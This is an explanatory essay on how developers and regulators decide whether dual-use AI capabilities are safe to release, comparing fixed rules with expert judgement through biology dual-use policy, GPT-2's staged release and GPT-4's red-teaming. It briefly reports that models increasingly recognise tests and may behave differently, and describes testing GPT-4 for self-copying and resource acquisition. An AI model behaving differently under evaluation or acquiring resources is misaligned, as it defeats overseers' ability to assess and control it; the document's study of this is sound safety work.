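# Deciding whether a dual-use AI capability is safe to release: fixed rules and expert judgement

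## What a release decision has to settle

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on large amounts of text and other data, that can write, code, translate and answer questions across many fields. Before a developer releases a new one, someone has to decide whether its abilities would help people cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Developers have mostly made that decision themselves, under policies they wrote voluntarily, though governments have recently begun to take part. Some people want the decision to follow rules fixed in advance, so that the same test result leads to the same outcome whoever is in charge. Others doubt that anyone can write such rules for a technology this new, and would rather rely on experts who try to foresee how people might misuse each model.

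A dual-use capability is one that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a cybersecurity example, in which a user asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never allowed. The volunteer who maintains a widely used program would make this request in order to repair it, but a thief who had copied the program's code could type the same words and get the same list of flaws.

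AI models are good at finding flaws in software. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest held by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. One AI system, working without human help, found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and some that nobody had planted. A model that refused all requests to find flaws would deprive defenders of a great deal of help, while attackers could use another model that did not refuse. Biology presents the same problem, since advice on why a virus experiment failed is useful both to a vaccine laboratory and to someone trying to make a weapon.

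### Why a model is unlike a drug or an aircraft

Regulators already decide whether other dangerous products may go on sale. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration analyse the condition a drug is meant to treat, and approve the drug if its benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended population (FDA, *Development & Approval Process*). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that this is workable because the regulator knows it is regulating a molecule, and because the list of things that could go wrong, though endless in theory, is manageable in practice. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers know to look for liver damage and have statistics for estimating how likely it is.

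Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model is not intended for a particular condition or population. Its users work out what it is good for, often after release. Carpenter and Ezell add that it is hard to define the regulated product, because many parties build, adapt and run a model, and that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many possible harms. They do not think all these obstacles are permanent. The FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental method, and Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing to remove some of the difficulties with AI.

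Aviation uses explicit numerical limits on risk, but Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers' safety policies typically contain none. Computer scientists cannot yet give a firm, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Engineers also decide how far and how high an aircraft should fly before they build it, whereas AI developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do.

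A developer's test results may soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that outside teams have got stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had measured. The teams used scaffolding, software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools that appear next year. It adds that an attacker might combine two models, one good at ideas and one good at carrying them out, to do what neither could do alone. The Forum advises leaving a margin for such improvements or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time.

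### Choices between releasing and withholding

To release a model is to make it available to anyone outside the company that developed it. A developer can give the model to a few selected partners, such as security firms or outside testers. It can stage the release, admitting larger and larger groups while it watches for trouble. It can also offer the model to the public as an online service that runs on computers the developer controls. The developer can then add safeguards to limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, checking who the users are, and closing the accounts of those who break the rules.

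The most open choice is to publish the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. People can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, and adapt it to purposes the developer never thought of, such as work in a language few companies serve. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Developers often combine these options. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it was the company's most capable model for cybersecurity. OpenAI had trained it to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. Security professionals could apply for "trusted access" if these safeguards interfered with their legitimate work. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI had two levels of trusted access. It recommended the ordinary model with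 trusted access to most defenders, and offered a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for jobs such as penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to see whether a flaw is real. Before approving an application, OpenAI considers who the applicant is, what they want to do and what the risks are. Under an arrangement like this, much of the company's judgement is about individual users rather than the model, and it has to judge each new application.

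### Capability, marginal risk and overall risk

Safeguards can make a more capable model safer to release than a weaker one. Suppose that one model can find usable flaws in 60 out of 100 programs, and a weaker model in 40. The stronger model's developer keeps it on its own servers, vets the users who want its full abilities, and blocks most suspicious requests from everyone else. The weaker model's developer publishes the weights. A criminal who removes the weaker model's refusals can attack all 40 programs. With the stronger model, the same criminal can use only the answers that get past the safeguards, perhaps enough to attack ten. Vetted defenders can also use the stronger model to find flaws in all 60 programs and repair them. The stronger model is the safer release only while the safeguards work and nobody steals its weights.

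The risk also depends on what else is available. If criminals can already download a different model that finds flaws in the same 40 programs, publishing the weaker model gives them little they didn't have. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what other models, books and the internet already create. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning in February 2026. It expected many models with strong hacking abilities, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and concluded that defenders should have its own model first. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in accepting it, and any developer can make the same argument for every release.

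Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can greatly raise the overall risk from all available models and tools, even if the marginal risk of each release looks acceptable. If each of ten successive releases made a serious attack 10 per cent more likely than before, a decision-maker who looked only at marginal risk would approve all ten, because none would look alarming beside its predecessor. The attack would then be about 2.6 times as likely as at the start.

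### Fixed rules and standards

A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a fixed rule, and a driver who does 70 has broken it whatever the weather or traffic. "Drive carefully" is a standard. To decide whether a driver obeyed it, a court has to judge how much care the conditions that day called for. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a rule as a law that attaches a definite result to specified facts, and a standard as one that requires someone to apply a general principle to the particular case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, says that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards. For AI models, "no release if the model scores above 50 per cent on this test" would be a fixed rule, and "no release if the risk is unacceptable" would be a standard.

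Few laws are purely rules or purely standards. Korobkin describes how a speed limit becomes more like a standard when courts excuse drivers who were swerving to avoid a crash or taking a sick friend to hospital. The more exceptions courts make, the less drivers can know in advance what the law allows. A standard can also become more like a rule. A law may say only that landlords must provide "habitable" homes, but once judges treat an early ruling against an unheated flat as settling all later cases, the law contains a rule about heating.

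AI policy also mixes rules and standards. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which uses "principle" for what Korobkin calls a "standard", notes that hybrids are much more common in practice than pure versions. One of its examples of a possible rule is that developers must evaluate an advanced system for dangerous capabilities before they release it. That rule would require a test, but someone would still have to judge which results were bad enough to stop the release.

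A common hybrid uses a fixed trigger to start an expert review. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a developer might set a threshold for training computation, so that models below it skip the full assessment and models above it go to specialists. Small models with specialised abilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, are an exception that calls for judgement.

Other hybrids require judgement to decide whether the rule has been triggered. Several developers have promised stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, a described level of ability. One example from Bengio and colleagues is the ability to "meaningfully assist novices" in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The promise is written as a rule, but somebody has to decide how much help is meaningful. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their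 models had crossed such a threshold, and added the safeguards as a precaution.

### How people assess a model

Whoever decides needs evidence about what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum between them describe five main ways of getting it:

- Automated tests, also called benchmarks, put a fixed set of questions or tasks to the model and score the results.
- In red-teaming, people or programs attack or misuse the model on purpose, to find harms before others do.
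- Threat modelling traces a path from a particular kind of attacker, through the steps that this attacker must complete, to a particular harm.
- Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a harmful task, or a harmless substitute for it, with the model than with other tools alone.
- Comparison with earlier models uses test scores to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one that is already in use.

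Some methods take much more time and effort than others. A comparison based on automated tests takes days, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and is often enough for a model weaker than the leading ones. For a stronger model, assessors may test whether it removes a "bottleneck", a step that experts believe stops most would-be attackers, such as skilled laboratory work. If the model appears to remove every bottleneck the assessors can identify, they may then simulate a large part of an attack, with novices attempting the steps with and without the model's help.

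Even an automatically marked test depends on somebody's judgement about what to test. If the experts pick the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in some other way. A test also becomes less useful when many models score near the top, because it no longer distinguishes between them. Bengio and colleagues call such a test saturated. They also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. Red-teamers can follow up surprises that a fixed test would miss, but their results vary with who takes part, how long they have and what access they get, and finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

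None of these methods settles how much danger is too much. The Forum's report mainly describes its member companies' practices and leaves that question to future work. Bengio and colleagues found no established pre-release check on a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

To judge a release decision, people need to know what the written rule required at the time and whether it gave an answer. They also need to know what experts foresaw and how specific they were, who made the decision, who outside the developer could check the evidence, and what happened afterwards. The Forum recommends keeping the people who assess a model separate from those who decide on its release, because the deciders also have to weigh the company's other priorities. Outside checks are difficult because developers keep much of the evidence to themselves. The effects of a decision are often the hardest thing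 to establish. Investigators can seldom tell how much a model contributed to a cyberattack, so a release with no known victims may have been safe, lucky, or harmful in ways that nobody traced. When a developer withholds a model, nobody finds out what harm its release would have done.

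## Dual-use biology research: lists of agents and review committees

Biologists faced the problem of dual-use knowledge long before AI developers did. For more than twenty years, US officials and their scientific advisers have tried to manage it with lists of dangerous organisms, expert committees, and several combinations of the two.

### An unexpected result and the Fink report

In 2001, researchers in Australia altered mousepox, a virus that infects mice, while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine to limit the number of wild mice. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, recount that the altered virus was unexpectedly more dangerous than the natural one, even to mice that were immune to mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people worried that somebody might use the finding to make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus.

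The Australian government still judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Later that year, somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. *Dual-use decision making* records that the letters infected 22 people and killed five. Misuse of biology then became an urgent question for policymakers.

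In 2004, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair. The committee found that no national or international body had the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before anyone carried it out. In response, it named seven classes of "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a disease spread more easily, or help a pathogen escape detection.

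The Fink committee wanted experts to review these experiments and did not propose banning them. Researchers would state, on a form they already filled in, whether they thought a project fell into one of the classes. A biosafety committee at their institution would then review the project and pass difficult cases to a national committee. Scientific journals would decide whether a finished paper was too dangerous to publish. The Fink committee also called for a new advisory board of scientists and security experts, and in 2005 the government convened one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

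All seven classes describe what an experiment would achieve, so a researcher has to foresee the result to fill in the form correctly. The Australian team did not expect its virus to defeat immunity and would probably have answered "no". A reviewer who knew more about immunology might have caught the danger, but only if the project had reached such a reviewer. The committee had limited its classes to plausible dangers from microbes and expected later reviewers to add more.

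### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The board's hardest case came in autumn 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu in people. Scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, so the result was an important warning, but it might also have helped someone make such a virus on purpose. The board unanimously advised both groups to publish the general finding without the details needed to repeat the work, with the full data available only to vetted experts.

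By 30 March 2012 the board had reversed its position. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further corrections.

In between, the authors had presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting in February and rewritten their papers. New information about how the virus was evolving in nature also persuaded most members that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The board's earlier compromise was also no longer available, so members had to choose between publishing and not publishing. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the board, report that officials told members that leaving out details would trigger export-control rules and that sharing those details privately with selected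 experts was not feasible.

The majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority concluded from Fouchier's revised paper that his viruses did appear to be both, and that the paper would be immediately useful to an attacker. They also doubted the benefits, because the existing surveillance system was poorly equipped to use the data.

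One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that officials had arranged the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred", as Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Osterholm wrote that most of the invited experts did this kind of research and had an interest in the decision, while nobody from front-line flu surveillance attended. He also called the classified security briefing nearly useless, though he thought it had swayed many members. Osterholm still had concerns about Fouchier's paper, so he was not a neutral witness, and the officials responsible had not replied when Maher's article appeared. But Imperiale and Casadevall similarly observe that almost everyone at the February meeting was an influenza researcher.

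The split over Fouchier's paper is better evidence that expert review is inconsistent than the board's reversal, since the board had new evidence and fewer options the second time. Eighteen people read the same manuscript and heard the same briefings, but disagreed about both what the virus could do and how much risk to accept. A board with a few different members might have voted the other way on that paper, though probably not on Kawaoka's.

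### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

While the board was reconsidering, the government released a policy meant to catch such research much earlier. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), agencies that funded or conducted biology research had to review their projects in this order:

1. Check whether the project involves any of 15 named agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium or highly pathogenic bird flu.
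2. Check whether it produces, aims to produce or can reasonably be expected to produce any of seven effects, most of them similar to the Fink classes.
3. If it meets both conditions, judge whether it is "dual use research of concern", meaning that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.
4. If so, assess the risks and benefits and work out a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk, for example by changing the experiment, tightening security or deciding how to publish.
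5. If no such plan is enough, ask the authors to leave details out of their papers, classify the research, or refuse to fund it.

Under a fixed rule, research went to expert review if it involved one of fifteen listed agents and was expected to produce one of seven listed effects. Anyone could look up an agent on the list, but the effects had to be forecast, and the later steps required a good deal of judgement. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that officials did not indicate how reviewers should quantify the risks and benefits.

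The policy would not have covered the mousepox experiment. The result matched one of the seven effects, disrupting immunity, but mousepox was not one of the 15 agents. No coronavirus was on the list either, although the Fink committee had mentioned SARS, which is caused by a coronavirus, eight years earlier. A federally funded laboratory could have made a coronavirus more transmissible without triggering a review under the policy. The government did not issue separate guidance on potential pandemic pathogens until 2017.

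Even research that involved a listed agent could escape review. In 2005 two researchers published a model of how vulnerable the milk supply was to contamination with botulinum toxin. The toxin was on the 2012 list, but modelling an attack does not clearly produce any of the seven effects.

Lists can also burden harmless work. A small change to a listed bacterium might technically give it one of the seven effects without adding anything an attacker could use. The agency would still have to take the project to the third step, and the researchers would have to wait for the answer. Adding more agents to the list closes some gaps but also sends more harmless projects to review.

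### More agents and more judgement in 2024

In May 2024 the White House science office tried to close the gaps with the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which divided risky research into two categories. Category 1 still used a list of agents, but a much longer one. It included all the agents that federal law already controlled as serious threats, all those in the highest laboratory risk group and most of those in the next, with named exceptions including tuberculosis bacteria and HIV. The policy also expanded the seven effects to nine.

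Category 2 had no list of agents. It covered any pathogen that researchers could reasonably expect their changes to make able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease. The starting organism did not matter, so a project to turn a harmless animal virus into a pandemic threat would count.

This approach depends heavily on what "reasonably anticipated" means. The policy defined a reasonably anticipated outcome as one that people with relevant expertise would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not have to be confident that it would happen, and could disregard outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely. The drafters put no number on this, so two virologists applying the definition honestly could disagree about whether a one-in-fifty chance was non-trivial.

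The researcher leading a project had to make the first assessment. The institution's review committee and the funding agency then checked it, and Category 2 projects could also go to the government department above the agency. Review continued after the work began, so that a surprising result could still bring a project under the policy. One of the policy's guiding principles was that "no policy or set of guidelines can anticipate every possible situation", and that researchers therefore needed good judgement.

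Institutions differ in how they exercise that judgement. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of US institutions, found that reviews of experiments outside the dual-use policy were more common at public and non-profit institutions than at commercial ones, and more common at institutions with larger biosafety teams. Institutions with larger teams also did more of the research in question, so some of the difference may reflect a greater need for review. The survey did not give the same proposal to several committees, which would have tested more directly whether they agree.

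Imperiale and Casadevall had already argued in 2015 that local biosafety committees and journal editors were not able to make this assessment. They wanted a national board with access to security information. A single board would at least keep two universities from getting opposite answers about similar experiments, although the H5N1 vote suggests its members would often disagree.

### The replacement for the 2024 policy

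Institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, requiring the policy to be revised or replaced within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order called for stronger independent oversight, enforcement, and a clear definition of the research covered. It also made agencies suspend federally funded projects that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives an organism properties that make it more dangerous.

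The replacement took more than a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, supersedes the policies of 2012 and 2024 and the guidance issued between them. Its drafters describe it as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. The seven outcomes are nearly the same as in 2012, but they now apply to any microorganism or biological toxin that can harm a living thing. Research that meets the definition gets no federal money, which is a more severe consequence than before.

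An agency may not fund a project that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could seriously harm society. If the project only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome and harm, the agency may fund it after review by a new national body. A researcher therefore has to distinguish a substantial risk from a mere possibility. Potential medical benefits also have to be weighed against the harm. The ban is as firm as a fixed rule, but someone has to apply a standard to decide whether it covers a particular experiment.

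Researchers must state in writing whether their work meets either definition. Those who fail to recognise and report banned research can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding, and so can their institutions. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said there was nothing to review. These powers should discourage careless or dishonest answers, but they also give an unsure researcher a strong reason to drop a harmless project.

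Critics expect the policy to have that effect. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article on why the rules are controversial, quotes two American scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls on risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist, believes it is meant to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease. Forty projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 list would have excluded tuberculosis bacteria from Category 1 by name. Dropping the list did not prevent harmless work from being suspended, at least while officials were deciding what the broader definition covered.

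The new system is still being put in place at the end of 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review bodies exist.

### What carries over to AI models

Lists and outcome-based definitions fail in AI in much the same ways as in biology. A fixed set of tests can miss a dangerous ability, as the 2012 list would have missed mousepox, and equally qualified people may disagree about whether a model's risk is substantial. Auditing negative findings could work in both fields. A regulator could re-examine a sample of the models that developers had judged harmless, which would test the developers' judgement where they have least reason to question it.

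The US biology policies depend mostly on public money. An agency can refuse a grant, but the 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would take further legislation. Companies pay for most of the leading AI models themselves, so governments would need another source of authority over those models. The 2026 policy also does not restrict most purely computational biology. Researchers may use software to design new organisms unless foreign countries or institutions that the government distrusts are involved, but the policy covers proposals to make the designs in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor AI's use in biology instead. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether general-purpose models help people make biological weapons.

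In 2012, the NSABB wanted to give sensitive details only to people with a legitimate need, but officials told the board they had no workable way to do so. AI developers can restrict access to their models in this way, as OpenAI does through trusted access. Publishing a model's weights removes that option, much as publishing a full paper does.

The largest difference is when review can happen. A committee can read a proposal for a biology experiment and ask for changes before the experiment begins. The proposal names the organism and the intended change, so experts have something specific to assess, even if the result may surprise them. A plan to train a general-purpose model gives reviewers much less to assess, because the model's abilities become known only after training. By then someone could steal the model, even if the developer decides against release.

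## GPT-2 and GPT-4: asking experts what could go wrong

A developer can let outside experts examine a model before the public can use it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and with GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023. The company had not published any test score or level of ability that would stop either release, so both decisions depended almost entirely on judgement.

### The misuses OpenAI feared from GPT-2

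GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more in a similar style. Users often needed several tries to get a good passage, and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI still considered the quality of its writing unprecedented.

The February announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four possible malicious uses. People might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or faked social media posts, or mass-produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. OpenAI added that there might be other uses it could not yet anticipate.

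OpenAI therefore withheld the full GPT-2 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published a version less than a tenth as large. It called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss what to publish, as biologists and security researchers had long done.

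In May, OpenAI switched from withholding the model to a "staged release", MIT Technology Review reports. The company would publish larger and larger versions, studying the effects of each before releasing the next. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
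| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

To decide on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size of model, how soon others would build something similar, whether anyone was misusing the smaller version, how much demand there was for good uses, and what experts advised. It concluded that many organisations could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version. It did not say how much weight it gave each factor, so an outsider with the same facts could not have worked out the decision.

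### What OpenAI's partners measured

Four universities and research centres studied the full model before its release. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers in the Cornell research judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, to imitate a propagandist, so the 72 per cent figure does not describe the model's average output.

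The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen texts) to produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They succeeded with all four, which showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any group wanted to or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

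OpenAI also built a program that detected about 95 per cent of the text written by the full GPT-2 model. The company thought a detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to be useful. Suppose that one social media post in 100 is machine-written, and that a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of post. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so more than four in five of the flagged posts would be the work of people.

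It is unclear how these results affected the releases. OpenAI wrote in August that the credibility research made it more cautious, but released the 774-million version in the same announcement. In November, it wrote that the small rise in credibility from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the full model. The rise from the May version was more than four times as large. OpenAI had not said in advance which comparison it would use or what score would be too high.

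Other organisations had also released larger language models by then, so withholding GPT-2 would have achieved less than in February. OpenAI finished the staged release partly to give other developers a complete example of the process. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases.

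### How the forecast turned out

Misuse was easier to see with GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering to developers as an online service in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Some produced spam for dubious medical products, and others used the model to act out racist fantasies.

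OpenAI named spam as a danger in 2019, more than a year before anyone outside the company could use GPT-3. But it prepared mainly for influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway public opinion by deception, and in 2022 it wrote that other kinds of misuse were more common than it had expected. It also limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A trial showed that the limit had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk.

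The 2019 list included at least one misuse that later occurred, but it did not help OpenAI decide what to prepare for first. It was also hard to prove wrong, because OpenAI gave no dates or quantities and left room for uses nobody had thought of. If its experts had predicted how many phishing campaigns would use such a model within two years, the company could have checked the prediction and learned how much to trust them next time.

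The lack of known misuse in 2019 is weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe to release. OpenAI couldn't monitor the copies of GPT-2 that people had downloaded, as it could with GPT-3 on its own servers. GPT-2 may also have been too unreliable to be worth a spammer's time. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more coherently.

### Publicity or cheap practice

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, a charge that people recalled in 2026 when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes how the announcement led to arguments on Twitter and Reddit and a wave of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". OpenAI's own wording was more tentative than the headlines, though it could have been sincerely worried and still welcomed the publicity.

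OpenAI's defenders could reply that the delay was useful practice for releasing more dangerous models, and that researchers lost little by it. It lasted nine months, and by August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. For the same reason, the delay probably prevented little harm. But Hugging Face, which makes software for language models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington copied the method and staged releases of their own.

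A staged release only works while the developer controls the later stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the service opened. Serious research on a model's social effects usually takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

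### How the GPT-4 red team worked

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. It released the model in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and safeguards, which is appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The red-teaming went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI made a first guess at the riskiest areas, based on problems with earlier models and on what people seemed to want to use GPT-4 for.
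2. It recruited more than 50 people with research or work experience in those areas, which included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare.
3. It gave them early versions of the model, including one with few safeguards, and later versions with safeguards still in development.
4. The testers looked for dangerous or otherwise harmful answers in their own fields and reported them.
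5. OpenAI changed the model or its safeguards, and testers tried again.
6. The company published the main findings in the system card, with selected examples.

In a later account of its methods, OpenAI says its own staff start with threat modelling, before outside testers begin. The testers then follow up whatever they find. Sifted reports that Paul Röttger, who researches online hate speech, asked GPT-4 for things like extremist recruitment messages, reported the harmful answers, and tested the model again after OpenAI had dealt with them.

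For *OpenAI's red team* in the *Financial Times*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour. For 50 people, that comes to 500 to 2,000 hours, at most about one person's working year. Millions of users could exceed that total within minutes of release.

OpenAI used the expert testers' prompts, along with prompts from users and its own models, to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. Another copy of GPT-4 graded the answers against written criteria, such as whether an answer was a refusal and whether it contained harmful content. Training rewarded the model for refusing dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones that closely resembled them. The testers' work also helped OpenAI choose which automatic tests to build, and the company trained filters to spot misuse after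 release.

In this way, OpenAI turned some of the experts' discoveries into rules that a program could apply thousands of times. It reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. That figure measures performance on kinds of harm that OpenAI already knew about.

The testers had no vote on the release. OpenAI thanked them by name in the system card and noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. It also asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might affect competition between AI developers, because it feared that a race would lower safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce that risk. OpenAI said concern about a race was one reason it had spent six months on safety work, but it did not have to follow the forecasters' advice.

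### What the testers found

Red-teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines to see whether the model would help somebody trying to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. GPT-4 made the research faster, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the model would be most useful to people without scientific training. But many answers were vague, impractical or wrong, and long answers were more likely to contain mistakes. The testers were experts and may have noticed errors that would have misled a novice. They did not estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model in this way.

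Cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some of the flaws in a short program but was poor at writing code to exploit them. It was better at phishing, and could draft a convincing message when given background information about the target.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. The versions that ARC tested could not. However, ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The system card acknowledged that ARC would need to test the released version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge that version.

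Testers also disagreed about how safe GPT-4 was. Murgia reports that those who studied national security differed in their opinions, though several noticed the answers becoming much safer over the months. Maarten Sap, who studies harmful language in AI models, thought OpenAI had done well at removing obvious abuse. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023), another tester, Aviv Ovadya, argued that the testing needed to be more robust. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since the testers were studying different dangers.

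### Why finding nothing proves little

Two weeks after the launch, hundreds of people in industry, policy and universities called for a halt to developing more powerful models. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried ...*, reports that they wanted shared protocols and independent oversight to ensure that AI systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Red-teaming cannot provide that assurance. It can reveal dangerous answers, but a model that gives only harmless ones during testing may still be able to give dangerous ones.

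If testers try 3,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 attempts of the same kind by real attackers would succeed. A million such attempts could still produce almost 1,000 successes. Real attackers are also likely to try things that the testers did not, and to share whatever works.

Microsoft's red team came to a similar view after testing more than 100 AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) argues that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". It cites research showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some input exists that will elicit it. Developers can repeatedly attack and repair a model until misusing it costs more than it is worth to most attackers. Whether that is safe enough depends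 on the harm. A spammer will probably give up if each message becomes expensive, but a state trying to build a weapon may continue.

The results also depend on who does the testing. OpenAI acknowledged that most of its testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choices favoured risks academics and AI companies were already thinking about. According to Murgia, the only tester from Africa was Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi. He found that GPT-4 gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. Roya Pakzad, who tested it in English and Farsi, found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi.

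Such differences are hard to predict. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. They were unsure whether this would hold for languages with less training text. A developer that assumed either result applied to every model could miss a serious problem or waste its testers' time.

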